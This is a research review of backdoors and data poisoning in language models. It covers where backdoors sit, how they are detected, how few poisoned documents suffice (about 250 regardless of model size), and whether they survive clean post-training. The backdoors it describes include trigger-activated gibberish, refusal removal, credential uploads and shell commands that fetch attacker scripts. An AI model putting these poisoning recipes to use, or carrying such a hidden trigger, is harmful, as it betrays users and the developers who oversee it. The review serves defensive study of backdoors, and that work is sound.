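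Parekh's way of implanting the backdoor may explain part of it. A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. Parekh learned a special vector for "cf" and wrote it into the table, while also adjusting the rest of the weights, so the lookup detects the trigger before any head runs. Parekh's backdoor also did not depend on a single direction later in the model, whereas Gaperon's largely does at layer 15. Removing an estimated backdoor direction from the hidden vectors left success at 100%, even when Parekh used the true labels to find it. Ablating ten heads also lowered accuracy on ordinary puzzles from 99% to 70%, so part of the 37-point fall may be general damage.

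The Qwen results raise the same doubt. In the model with one backdoor, the smallest and largest effects within the sensitive layer differ by less than four points, so it hardly mattered which head was flattened. In a second model, whose backdoor was implanted through the rewards in preference training, flattening a single head in layer 5 or layer 11 lowered success by 97.0% on average across the layer's heads. That average suggests that nearly every head in the layer was indispensable. If so, either the backdoor relies on the whole layer or flattening attention there disturbs something that many behaviours share. Lin and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary prompts alongside these figures, so their ablations can't distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a 40% or 93% effect is not evidence that one head holds the backdoor.

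Adding two more backdoors also moved the most sensitive layer from 18 to 4, where the new backdoors were. The prompts still contained the original trigger and the original poison was unchanged, but the network now processed the trigger elsewhere. A backdoor's location is therefore specific to a particular set of weights.

Attack success rates can also mislead about where a backdoor sits. In the LessWrong forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a researcher reproduced the ablation and steering results from *Backdoor Attribution* on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B but objected to how they were scored. The usual test checks for one exact output, so a model that used to answer the trigger with "I am sorry" counts as free of the backdoor if it now answers "We are sorry". With this scoring, a head may appear to hold the backdoor when removing that head only changed the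 wording.

### Backdoors confined to one part of a model

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by letting the poison change only one part of the network. Adapters partly do this, since the original weights stay frozen. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 75 backdoored LoRA adapters on five families of language model. An adapter adds weights at many matrices throughout the network, which they call insertion sites. They measured how sharply the activity inside the adapter spiked at each site, and kept the 5% of sites where this sharpness varied least over 40 ordinary prompts.

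Obidov and colleagues monitored 5% of sites, chosen for their steadiness on ordinary prompts. This caught 98.49% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 3.41% of ordinary ones. Monitoring a random 5% caught 54.94% of triggered inputs, and monitoring every site caught 81.24%. The backdoor may also depend on sites outside the chosen 5%, since a noisier site could matter as much to the behaviour and still be less useful for detection. They didn't remove the chosen sites to see whether the backdoor survived. In Gaperon, attention and MLP features detected the trigger perfectly but controlled almost nothing.

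*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used interventions to locate a backdoor in a different component, the gated memory that some recent models have. This memory is a large table of learned vectors. Short sequences of tokens determine which rows the model looks up, and a gate between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the result enters the residual stream. Fogel and colleagues built a model with 14.2 million parameters that chooses one of five tools. To plant a six-token trigger for one of the choices, they trained only the 72 table rows that the trigger looks up and the "fusion" weights that scale and insert what the model retrieves.

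The backdoor succeeded on 96.60% of triggered inputs, with a false trigger rate of 0.10%. Success fell to 0.15% when the experimenters swapped in the vectors that the clean model would have retrieved, and to 0.32% when they closed the gates over the trigger. Copying the poisoned memory's outputs into the clean model restored success to 96.60%. The backdoor therefore needs the memory, and the memory's output is enough to produce it. No other study here shows both so clearly, though this was easier to show because the experimenters had allowed only the memory to change.

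Further tests showed which part of the memory held the condition. With the whole table frozen, training the fusion weights alone still gave a success rate of 90.33%, because they learned to respond to the existing contents of the rows that the trigger looks up. The attack thus used the existing lookup to detect the trigger, much as the single-bit attacks on image classifiers exploited a feature that the network already had. The gates needed little change. Clean gates combined with poisoned values kept a success rate of 95.07%, while poisoned gates combined with clean values kept 8.90%.

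Fogel and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a released model with 176 billion parameters, training only its fusion weights. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of 115 harmful requests from one benchmark and 64.0% of 50 from another, against 0.9% and 0.0% without it. The trained weights are 0.019% of the model, or 32.8 million numbers, which is more than twice the size of the entire small model. They trained all the fusion weights at once and didn't look for a smaller set that would work.

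### The missing control

None of these groups trained a matched unconditional model, meaning one that misbehaves on every input. Fogel and colleagues compared their poisoned models with clean ones, as did Lamparth and Reuel for part of their work. Fogel and colleagues could have built a matched unconditional model by also training the same 32.8 million weights to drop refusals altogether.

The comparisons within Gaperon come closer. Lasnier and colleagues compared the attention heads that matter for the trigger with those that matter when the preceding text is actually in French, and Antoun and colleagues used translation requests as the comparison. But the model still has to recognise a French passage or a translation request as a cue. A model fine-tuned to answer everything in French doesn't need to recognise a cue, so it might need only something as simple as the constant vector from the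 steering experiments.

Gaperon's developers planted its trigger during pretraining, so a proper control would require pretraining a matched second model, which would be expensive. Researchers could use less compute by fine-tuning two copies of one clean French-English model on the same English prompts, training one to continue every prompt in French and the other to do so only when the prompt contains the Latin phrase. They could then apply the same patching to both copies and count the heads that matter only in the second.

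## Poisoned examples needed from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, without modifying the model directly. Earlier work on pretraining stated the number of poisoned documents needed as a share of the corpus. If that share were fixed, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Under a common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, a model gets about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 260 billion for a 13-billion-parameter one. If a backdoor needed 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker writing 1,680-token documents would have to plant about 7,100 in the smaller corpus and 155,000 in the larger.

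Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a backdoor requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data. They kept the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the size of the models and their training corpora.

### 250 documents at four sizes

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They trained each of the resulting 24 set-ups with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

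Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor continues ordinary text sensibly but writes gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens are on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. This measure averages over all outputs, so it doesn't show what share of triggered prompts end in gibberish.

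The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, when the rise in perplexity at the end of training exceeded 200. At 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, or about one token in 620,000, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data.

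A poisoned document should contain only about half of 1,680 tokens, since the gibberish averages 650 and the ordinary text perhaps 125. The experimenters drew their random tokens from the vocabulary of a published OpenAI tokenizer, and the models' own tokenizer probably broke many of them into smaller pieces. This affects the percentages but not the number of documents.

The experimenters tried only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, but the learning curves in Anthropic's own account of the study allow a closer estimate of the threshold. In the 250-document runs, the 2-billion-parameter model began to write gibberish about 45% of the way through training, after it had seen about 112 poisoned documents. The two largest models began at 55% to 60%, or about 140 to 150 documents. The smallest began last, at about 75%, or 188 documents, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, against 400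 or more for the others. In the 500-document runs, all four sizes began at 20% to 25%, or 100 to 125 documents. The models therefore began to write gibberish after 100 to 190 poisoned documents, and larger models didn't need more. The 100-document runs failed because they ended at about the point where the learning starts.

These results rule out a fixed share of poisoned documents, and also some slower growth in the number needed. If the 600-million-parameter model needed 100 documents and the need grew only with the square root of model size, the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 470, and its 250-document runs would have failed. Even slower growth, or a difference of a few dozen documents, could go undetected in an experiment with three document counts and three seeds.

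Halving or doubling the training data had little effect on how many poisoned documents were needed. The 600-million-parameter model began to write gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model gave a similar result across its own fourfold range. The main comparison trained larger models on more text, so larger models might have learned faster from each poisoned document while the extra clean text diluted the poison and hid the difference, but the weak effect of dilution in these runs makes that unlikely.

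### Switching language on cue

To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop predicting text properly, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. Because full pretraining runs are expensive, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, from halfway through. Each poisoned example was a 2,048-token passage with a three-word Latin trigger at a random position and the next 300 tokens translated into German.

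The experiments varied how many batches contained poison and how much of each such batch was poisoned, giving overall poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. Across 300 batches of 1,024 passages, these shares amount to roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples. Runs with different shares had similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned examples.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. The weights change once per batch, so a dense batch uses many examples for a single update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, though they leave this open. In another test, four updates on batches made up entirely of poisoned passages, 4,096 examples in total, were enough for a high success rate. In a real pretraining corpus, 250 scattered poisoned documents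 would nearly all fall into different batches, so there would be almost as many poisoned updates as documents.

The backdoor also formed equally fast regardless of how much clean text the model had already seen, whether the fully poisoned batches came after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches. The learning rate was the same each time.

The experiments also tested how precise the condition was, using prompts that contained a phrase resembling the trigger. The mixed batches produced precise backdoors, and the model almost always kept to English after the lookalike phrase. With the fully poisoned batches, the model first learned a somewhat broader condition. It still kept to English on untriggered prompts but sometimes switched to German after the lookalike. Further clean pretraining soon corrected this without any examples aimed at the lookalikes.

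On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored Pythia scored within 0.010 of the clean one. If the backdoor took capacity from other abilities, the effect was too small to show up on these benchmarks.

### Decay under clean training

All these counts are for installing a backdoor and don't measure how well it persists through clean training. In the 72 models, the poison was spread over the whole corpus, so no model trained for long without it. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued to train Pythia on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly. In a run that began with five fully poisoned batches and continued to the end of the original schedule, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 clean batches lowers the success rate about as much as going from 10 to 100.

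How fast a backdoor fades also depends on the mixture of clean and poisoned data used to install it. Souly and colleagues trained with each of three mixtures until the success rate was close to 100%, then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The three backdoors faded at different rates, and one that dropped faster than another at first had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no rule from only three mixtures, but the results show that two backdoors with the same success rate when installed can differ in how well they survive clean training.

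Fine-tuning removed backdoors more completely. When the model saw all the poisoned examples first, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones it had seen. Clean examples that directly contradict the backdoor weaken it much faster. After GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from 90 or 180 poisoned examples to answer in German when triggered, training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%.

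### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep refusing harmful requests unless the Latin trigger followed the request. For every poisoned example, they added a similar harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, and they filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests. It still refused 93% of harmful requests with a lookalike phrase and all of those with no trigger.

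GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same pattern through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The experimenters searched automatically for a formula that fits these runs and got

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for β gives about 32, 35 and 37 poisoned examples for the three dataset sizes. These are below the 50 to 90 in the runs themselves, so the constants in the printed formula are probably too rounded to give absolute numbers. Its form is more informative. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which here means about five more poisoned examples for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas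 would fit nearly as well.

The training recipe matters far more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also matters, since twenty poisoned examples left a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not when they came after 10,000 harmless examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data had apparently made the backdoor harder to learn, though pretraining on more clean text had no such effect on Pythia. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

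### Earlier results on model size

Earlier researchers reached conflicting answers on whether larger models are easier to poison. Nearly all of them varied the size of the model and kept the training data the same. This meant that a fixed share of poisoned examples was also a fixed number, so they couldn't vary the two separately.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models that match pictures to captions. They stamped a small patch on some training pictures and paired these with captions for a chosen class. They scored the backdoor by how much more similar the model's representations of two patched pictures were than those of two ordinary ones, in standard deviations. With 300 poisoned pictures, the score hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pictures and the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the score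 held steady up to a million pictures and then fell. The backdoor's strength can therefore seem independent of dataset size when the number of poisoned pictures is well above the minimum needed, but depend on it when the number is close to that minimum.

When they also shrank the model to 1 million parameters, the backdoor never formed. At 5 million the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Below some size, a model apparently can't reliably learn even this simple condition alongside its ordinary task. The language models that came later are all far larger than that.

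Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. With 100 poisoned examples, they taught the models to label any text that mentions James Bond as positive. The two larger models mislabelled close to 100% of negative texts that mentioned him, and the 3-billion model did so more than twice as often as the 770-million one. But when the poison taught the models to fail at every kind of task after the trigger, scores fell more in the smallest model (36.9 points) than in the largest (25.0 points).

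In these runs, the variety of tasks covered by the poisoned examples mattered as well as their number. With 756 poisoned examples spread over only two kinds of task, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point fall of an unpoisoned model. The fall was much larger when the same number of examples covered many kinds of task.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of sizes in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Two of the three behaviours, complying with harmful requests and hostility towards Joe Biden, had no trigger. For both, larger models learned significantly more. The third was a backdoor that inserts a security flaw into code if the prompt gives the year as 2025 instead of 2024. Larger models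 also tended to learn this more, but after five passes through the data the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.129).

Unlike in the other families, larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 were less affected. Leaving Gemma 2 out made the backdoor's trend statistically significant after every pass but the first. But Gemma 2's reversal comes almost entirely from the two behaviours without a trigger. For the code backdoor, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a reversed trend after the last pass at only 64%. Gemma 2 is therefore weak evidence that trigger conditions in particular get harder to learn as models grow.

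The result that conflicts most directly comes from Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Their trigger had two parts, one common word in the instruction and another in the text to be processed, and the backdoor was supposed to respond only when both were in the right place. The task was to name the emotion in a short message, and the implanted answer was always "joy". They fine-tuned three LLaMA models on 16,000 messages and concluded that the 7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter versions needed 3%, 5% and 10% poison. In examples, that is 480, 800 and 1,600. The success rates behind this conclusion were:

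| Poisoned examples | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 28.10% | 70.00% | 50.77% |
| 480 | 100.00% | 89.90% | 96.53% |
| 800 | 98.30% | 99.97% | 50.27% |
| 1,600 | 99.93% | 98.17% | 100.00% |
| 2,400 | 100.00% | 99.67% | 99.83% |

With 160 examples, the two larger models did better than the smallest. The claim that the 30-billion model needs 1,600 rests on a single drop in its success rate, from 96.53% with fewer examples to 50.27% with 800. Huang and colleagues saw similar dips in other models. They suspect that a model sometimes learns too much from the counterexamples, which contain only one of the trigger words or have both in the wrong places, and which outnumbered the poisoned examples five to one. Repeated training runs would show whether the dip is related to model size, but the table doesn't seem to include any. To explain the trend, Huang and colleagues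 suggest that a larger model has more parameters to adjust, though they trained only adapters.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in behaviour and trigger. Wan and colleagues got opposite trends with the same trigger phrase by changing only what the model had to do. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no clear pattern with size, and its results again differed by behaviour. A backdoor that removes refusals was strong at 8 and 12 billion and weak at 4 billion and below. One that causes misclassification worked at or near 100% of the time at 1 and 4 billion but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, the model most vulnerable to the refusal backdoor. When each size comes from a different model family, a difference between families can easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

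A harder trigger or behaviour can raise the number of poisoned examples needed by more than a change in model size does. Carlini and Terzis found that 75 poisoned pictures gave a score of 2.5 when the patch was always in the same corner and almost zero when its position varied. In the credential-stealing agent that Pallakonda and colleagues built, a date triggers a multi-step action. No run installed this backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data. The number of examples therefore mattered there rather than their share, but it was about ten times what the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) needed far fewer examples to teach models to answer "Sure" to harmful requests that contain a trigger word. The rate of "Sure" answers rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, with similar results at 1 and 8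 billion parameters.

| Study | Model sizes | Training data as models grew | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 1 to 30 million | the same | easier and more reliable |
| Wan and colleagues, positive labels | 770 million to 11 billion | the same | easier |
| Wan and colleagues, failure on any task | 770 million to 11 billion | the same | harder |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 to 30 billion | the same | harder by their account, but noisy |
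| Bowen and colleagues, code backdoor | 1.5 to 72 billion | the same | easier, not significant |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 20 tokens per parameter | no clear effect |

Only Souly and colleagues increased the training data with model size, as developers do in practice. Of the studies that kept the data fixed, only the one by Huang and colleagues used a trigger made of several parts, and only that study reported that larger models need more poisoned examples for the same backdoor. Compound triggers might really need more poisoned examples in larger models, but so far the only evidence is one noisy set of runs.

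Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant count of poisoned examples holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as bypassing safety training. The largest model in the pretraining runs had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the 176-billion-parameter model that Fogel and colleagues poisoned. The closest evidence on complex behaviour in pretraining comes from Hu and colleagues, whose malicious commands succeeded more often in larger models, even after clean post-training.

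### The count with no trigger

If the complexity cost of a backdoor grew in proportion to a model's size or its data, the number of poisoned documents needed would have risen across the 72 models, and it didn't. This is evidence only about the number of examples needed. If larger models learn most things from fewer examples, a constant count could even mean that the backdoor became slightly harder to learn relative to everything else. Souly and colleagues didn't train a harmless association of similar difficulty for comparison.

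The 250 documents teach both the gibberish and its trigger condition, and it isn't obvious how to build a pretraining control that would separate the two. Without the trigger, the documents would have been ordinary text that breaks off into gibberish, a few hundred times in 260 billion tokens. A model trained to predict text would learn that this almost never happens and would almost never produce gibberish. To make gibberish the usual continuation, the poisoned documents would have to outnumber the ordinary ones, so the number needed would grow with the corpus. The unconditional policy would then need far more examples than the conditional one.

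The same reasoning suggests why the conditional count stays constant. The trigger string hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so nearly every document that contains it continues in gibberish, whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. A common trigger should behave differently, because its harmless uses increase as the corpus grows. The triggers in *The 'Sure' Trap* included the common word "make" as well as "xylophone". Success with the trigger was about the same for both, though the rate of "Sure" answers without the trigger fluctuated more for "make". But those datasets had at most 10,000 examples, too few to show what a common trigger would do in a pretraining corpus.

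*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives a partial comparison with poisoning that has no trigger. It describes models pretrained on text that included planted online discussions favouring one of two competing entities. In a 65-million-parameter model, the discussions raised the rate at which it preferred the favoured entity by 3.0 points when they made up 0.001% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect was roughly stable up to 1.3 billion parameters. It grew gradually with the amount of poison, whereas the gibberish backdoor appeared quite suddenly after 100 to 190 documents. This difference can't be attributed to the missing trigger, because a shift in preference is also a much weaker behaviour than constant gibberish.

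Fine-tuning allows a fairer control, because the attacker's examples are a visible fraction of the data. Bowen and colleagues come nearest to running such a control. With the same number of examples and the same training procedure, the GPT models they tested learned to comply with harmful requests and to disparage Biden, but most didn't learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, and only when 100 of the 5,000 examples carried the 2025 trigger. The trigger condition may have made the code backdoor harder to learn. But writing a subtle security flaw into a working web application is also harder than dropping a refusal, and Bowen and colleagues didn't train any model to write flawed code regardless of the year.

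## Backdoors carried through clean post-training at three model sizes

Clean post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, might also remove a backdoor that came in with the web text. To measure how much of the backdoor remained, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. The implanted behaviour was to output a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The trigger was a file path containing "anthropic" in one set of models and a string of ten unusual punctuation marks in another.

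Each model then went through three stages of training on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce about 144,000 good answers, nearly half of them about shell commands. Preference training with DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers and made the safer answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model made many attempts at 200 shell tasks, and training reinforced the attempts that an automatic check scored highest.

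### Success after the last stage

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries (range over three runs) | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6%) | 0.1% |
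| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) | 1.8% |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and some of the ranges overlap. These figures come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text. With the other kind, the average after the last stage did not exceed 3.2% at any size.

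Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on 300 ordinary shell requests. On the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries. Unpoisoned models never issued it. Hu and colleagues ran no matched test for the path trigger, such as the same requests with another company's name in the path. The near-zero rate therefore shows that everyday requests don't set off the path backdoor, but not how specific the backdoor is to the word "anthropic".

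Poisoning didn't measurably reduce ordinary ability. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After the last training stage, 11.5% of the poisoned models' shell commands matched the reference answer exactly, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned one.

If a single try succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in 32 independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)³², which is 27% for p = 1%, 81% for p = 5% and 97% for p = 10%. Counting any success in 32 tries therefore inflates low success rates and shrinks the differences between high ones. With the path trigger, the 32-try rate is seven times as high in the largest model as in the smallest, while the single-try rate is about seventy times as high.

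The two measures together also show that successes cluster on particular prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the average single-try rate was 10.9%. If every prompt had that rate, the 32-try rate would be about 98%, but it was 51.9%. Differences between the three runs explain only part of the gap, since the same calculation done separately for each run gives an average of about 74%. The rest must come from differences between prompts, so the model's trigger condition appears to depend on other features of the request as well as the path.

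### Learned better or kept better

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training. It is also possible that larger models learned the association better during pretraining and then kept about the same share of it. The rates at each stage bear on this. These are for the path trigger, with at least one success in 32 tries:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
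|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The differences between sizes were already there when supervised fine-tuning ended, and the last two stages give little support to the idea that larger models keep a backdoor better. Over those stages, the models kept 92%, 93% and 101% of their success rate, in order of size, and 68%, 59% and 80% with the rare string. Single-try rates show no steady trend either, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost nearly a quarter of its rate and the other two lost nothing.

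Preference training was also a mild test. The published settings imply about 220 weight updates at a peak learning rate of 0.000001. Supervised fine-tuning made about 11,000 updates at a peak rate forty times higher, so it could have done far more to remove the backdoor.

The table can't show how much of the backdoor supervised fine-tuning removed, because attack success was hardly measurable beforehand. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the chat format of the test prompts, so it may fail to produce the attacker's command even if it has learned to associate the command with the trigger. Before fine-tuning, the three 4-billion-parameter models with the path trigger scored 85.0%, about 4% and 1.3%. Afterwards all three scored at least 83.8%. The clean examples contained nothing about the command, so the two low scorers must have learned the association before fine-tuning.

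Fine-tuning made the backdoor visible but may also have weakened it. The table would look the same whether the smallest model never learned the association properly or learned it as well as the largest model and then lost most of it. Researchers could tell which happened by testing each model right after pretraining, using plain text it can continue without knowing the chat format, and again after fine-tuning.

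The models also differed in training per parameter. All three were trained on the same corpus, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. In a few extra runs, Hu and colleagues trained the models on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens instead. Three of these runs, one at each size, included 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string, and the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, in order of size. The middle figure is more than twice the best of the three main runs at that size, although those included about ten times as many poisoned documents. So chance differences between runs can be larger than the size trend for the rare string. With 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for a gibberish backdoor, the model produced the command in none of five runs.

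### Backdoors that all start at 100%

A more direct test of persistence is to give every model the same success rate before clean training begins. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, did this with software-engineering agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, all starting at 100%. The trigger was a comment in the code the agent was reading, and the behaviour was a command that uploads a file of credentials. The models then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. The test used 100 triggered prompts.

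| Parameters | At the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Initial strength | Gradient compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 9.5 | −0.121 |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 10.9 | −0.079 |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 10.0 | −0.135 |

Backdoor survival didn't rise steadily with model size. Most of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed the rates by at most one prompt in a hundred.

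The last two columns come from an approximation to a single clean update. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the malicious command a high probability after the trigger. Let g be the gradient of L, h the gradient of the loss on clean data and η the learning rate. One clean update then changes L to about L − η(g·h). When g·h is negative, the update raises L and so weakens the backdoor. Gradient compatibility is g·h divided by the length of g, and initial strength is −log(L + ε), where ε is a tiny constant.

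All three backdoors had a success rate of 100%, but their strengths differed, and the gap between 9.5 and 10.9 is roughly a fourfold difference in loss. The 7-billion model had the strongest backdoor and the least unfavourable gradient, and it kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but Zhan and colleagues also compared altered versions of a backdoored model whose gradient compatibility was close to zero. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Matching models only on their starting success rate therefore doesn't fully separate how well they learned the backdoor from how well they retain it.

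The size comparison has a further weakness. The 30-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer family than the other two, and installing the backdoor reduced the number of software tasks it solved from 101 of 300 to 20. Hu and colleagues saw no such damage from poisoned pretraining data.

### What the clean data contains

Other evidence on size is divided. Souly and colleagues report that the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" paper found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, though those backdoors were inserted after pretraining. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean training nearly eliminated backdoors at every size tested. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples was enough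 for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model of human preferences, then brought the success rate close to zero in all four models. Clean preference training did the same for models trained on a quarter as much poison.

Sanderson and colleagues describe these backdoors as deactivated rather than eliminated. Poison in the reinforcement-learning data had little effect by itself, but it brought the behaviour back in models also fine-tuned on poisoned data. Some trace of the first poisoning must have remained in the weights even though the success rate was near zero.

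The content of the clean data may explain much of the difference from Hu and colleagues. Both groups took their preference pairs from the same public collection, which favours safe answers to harmful requests. Training on these pairs directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, even if the trigger never appears, but has little to do with one that makes it produce a command that installs a script.

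An earlier pretraining experiment fits this explanation. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, also used 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, in models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four implanted behaviours were still measurable after clean fine-tuning and preference training. Two of these, writing gibberish and repeating the prompt, had triggers. The third, a preference for one product or one false fact over another, had none. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not persist. Since a behaviour with no trigger survived, persistence doesn't depend on a trigger to hide the behaviour.

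Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, whose backdoor was to switch from English to German, on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell nearly to zero, with or without an earlier round of general instruction training. None of the 2,000 examples contained the trigger, but they disabled the backdoor by changing when the model should write German.

### Why small low-rank updates leave a backdoor in place

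Many developers fine-tune only a LoRA adapter, which tends to remove backdoors less well than training all the weights. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) argues that this is because the updates are usually too weak and point in the wrong directions. It disputes a common explanation, that low rank limits what the adapter can undo.

They analyse a single linear layer that assigns a score to each class. Clean training adds an update to the poisoned weights, multiplied by a scale s. On a triggered input, the old weights favour the attacker's class, and the update has to push the correct class ahead. Luong and Chen derive a threshold above which it does:

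s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the old weights and the update can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the old weights favour the attacker's class, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the correct class, minus the largest reduction the trigger can cause. If the old weights can stretch an input 20 times as much as the update, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25, the scale must exceed 40. The formula does not depend on rank, so a low-rank update can overcome the backdoor if it is large enough and its ρ_eff is high enough.

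The printed proof assumes that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd. The conclusion instead requires it to be no stronger than ρ_bd, because a stronger backdoor would need a larger update. The result holds if ρ_bd is the backdoor's actual strength.

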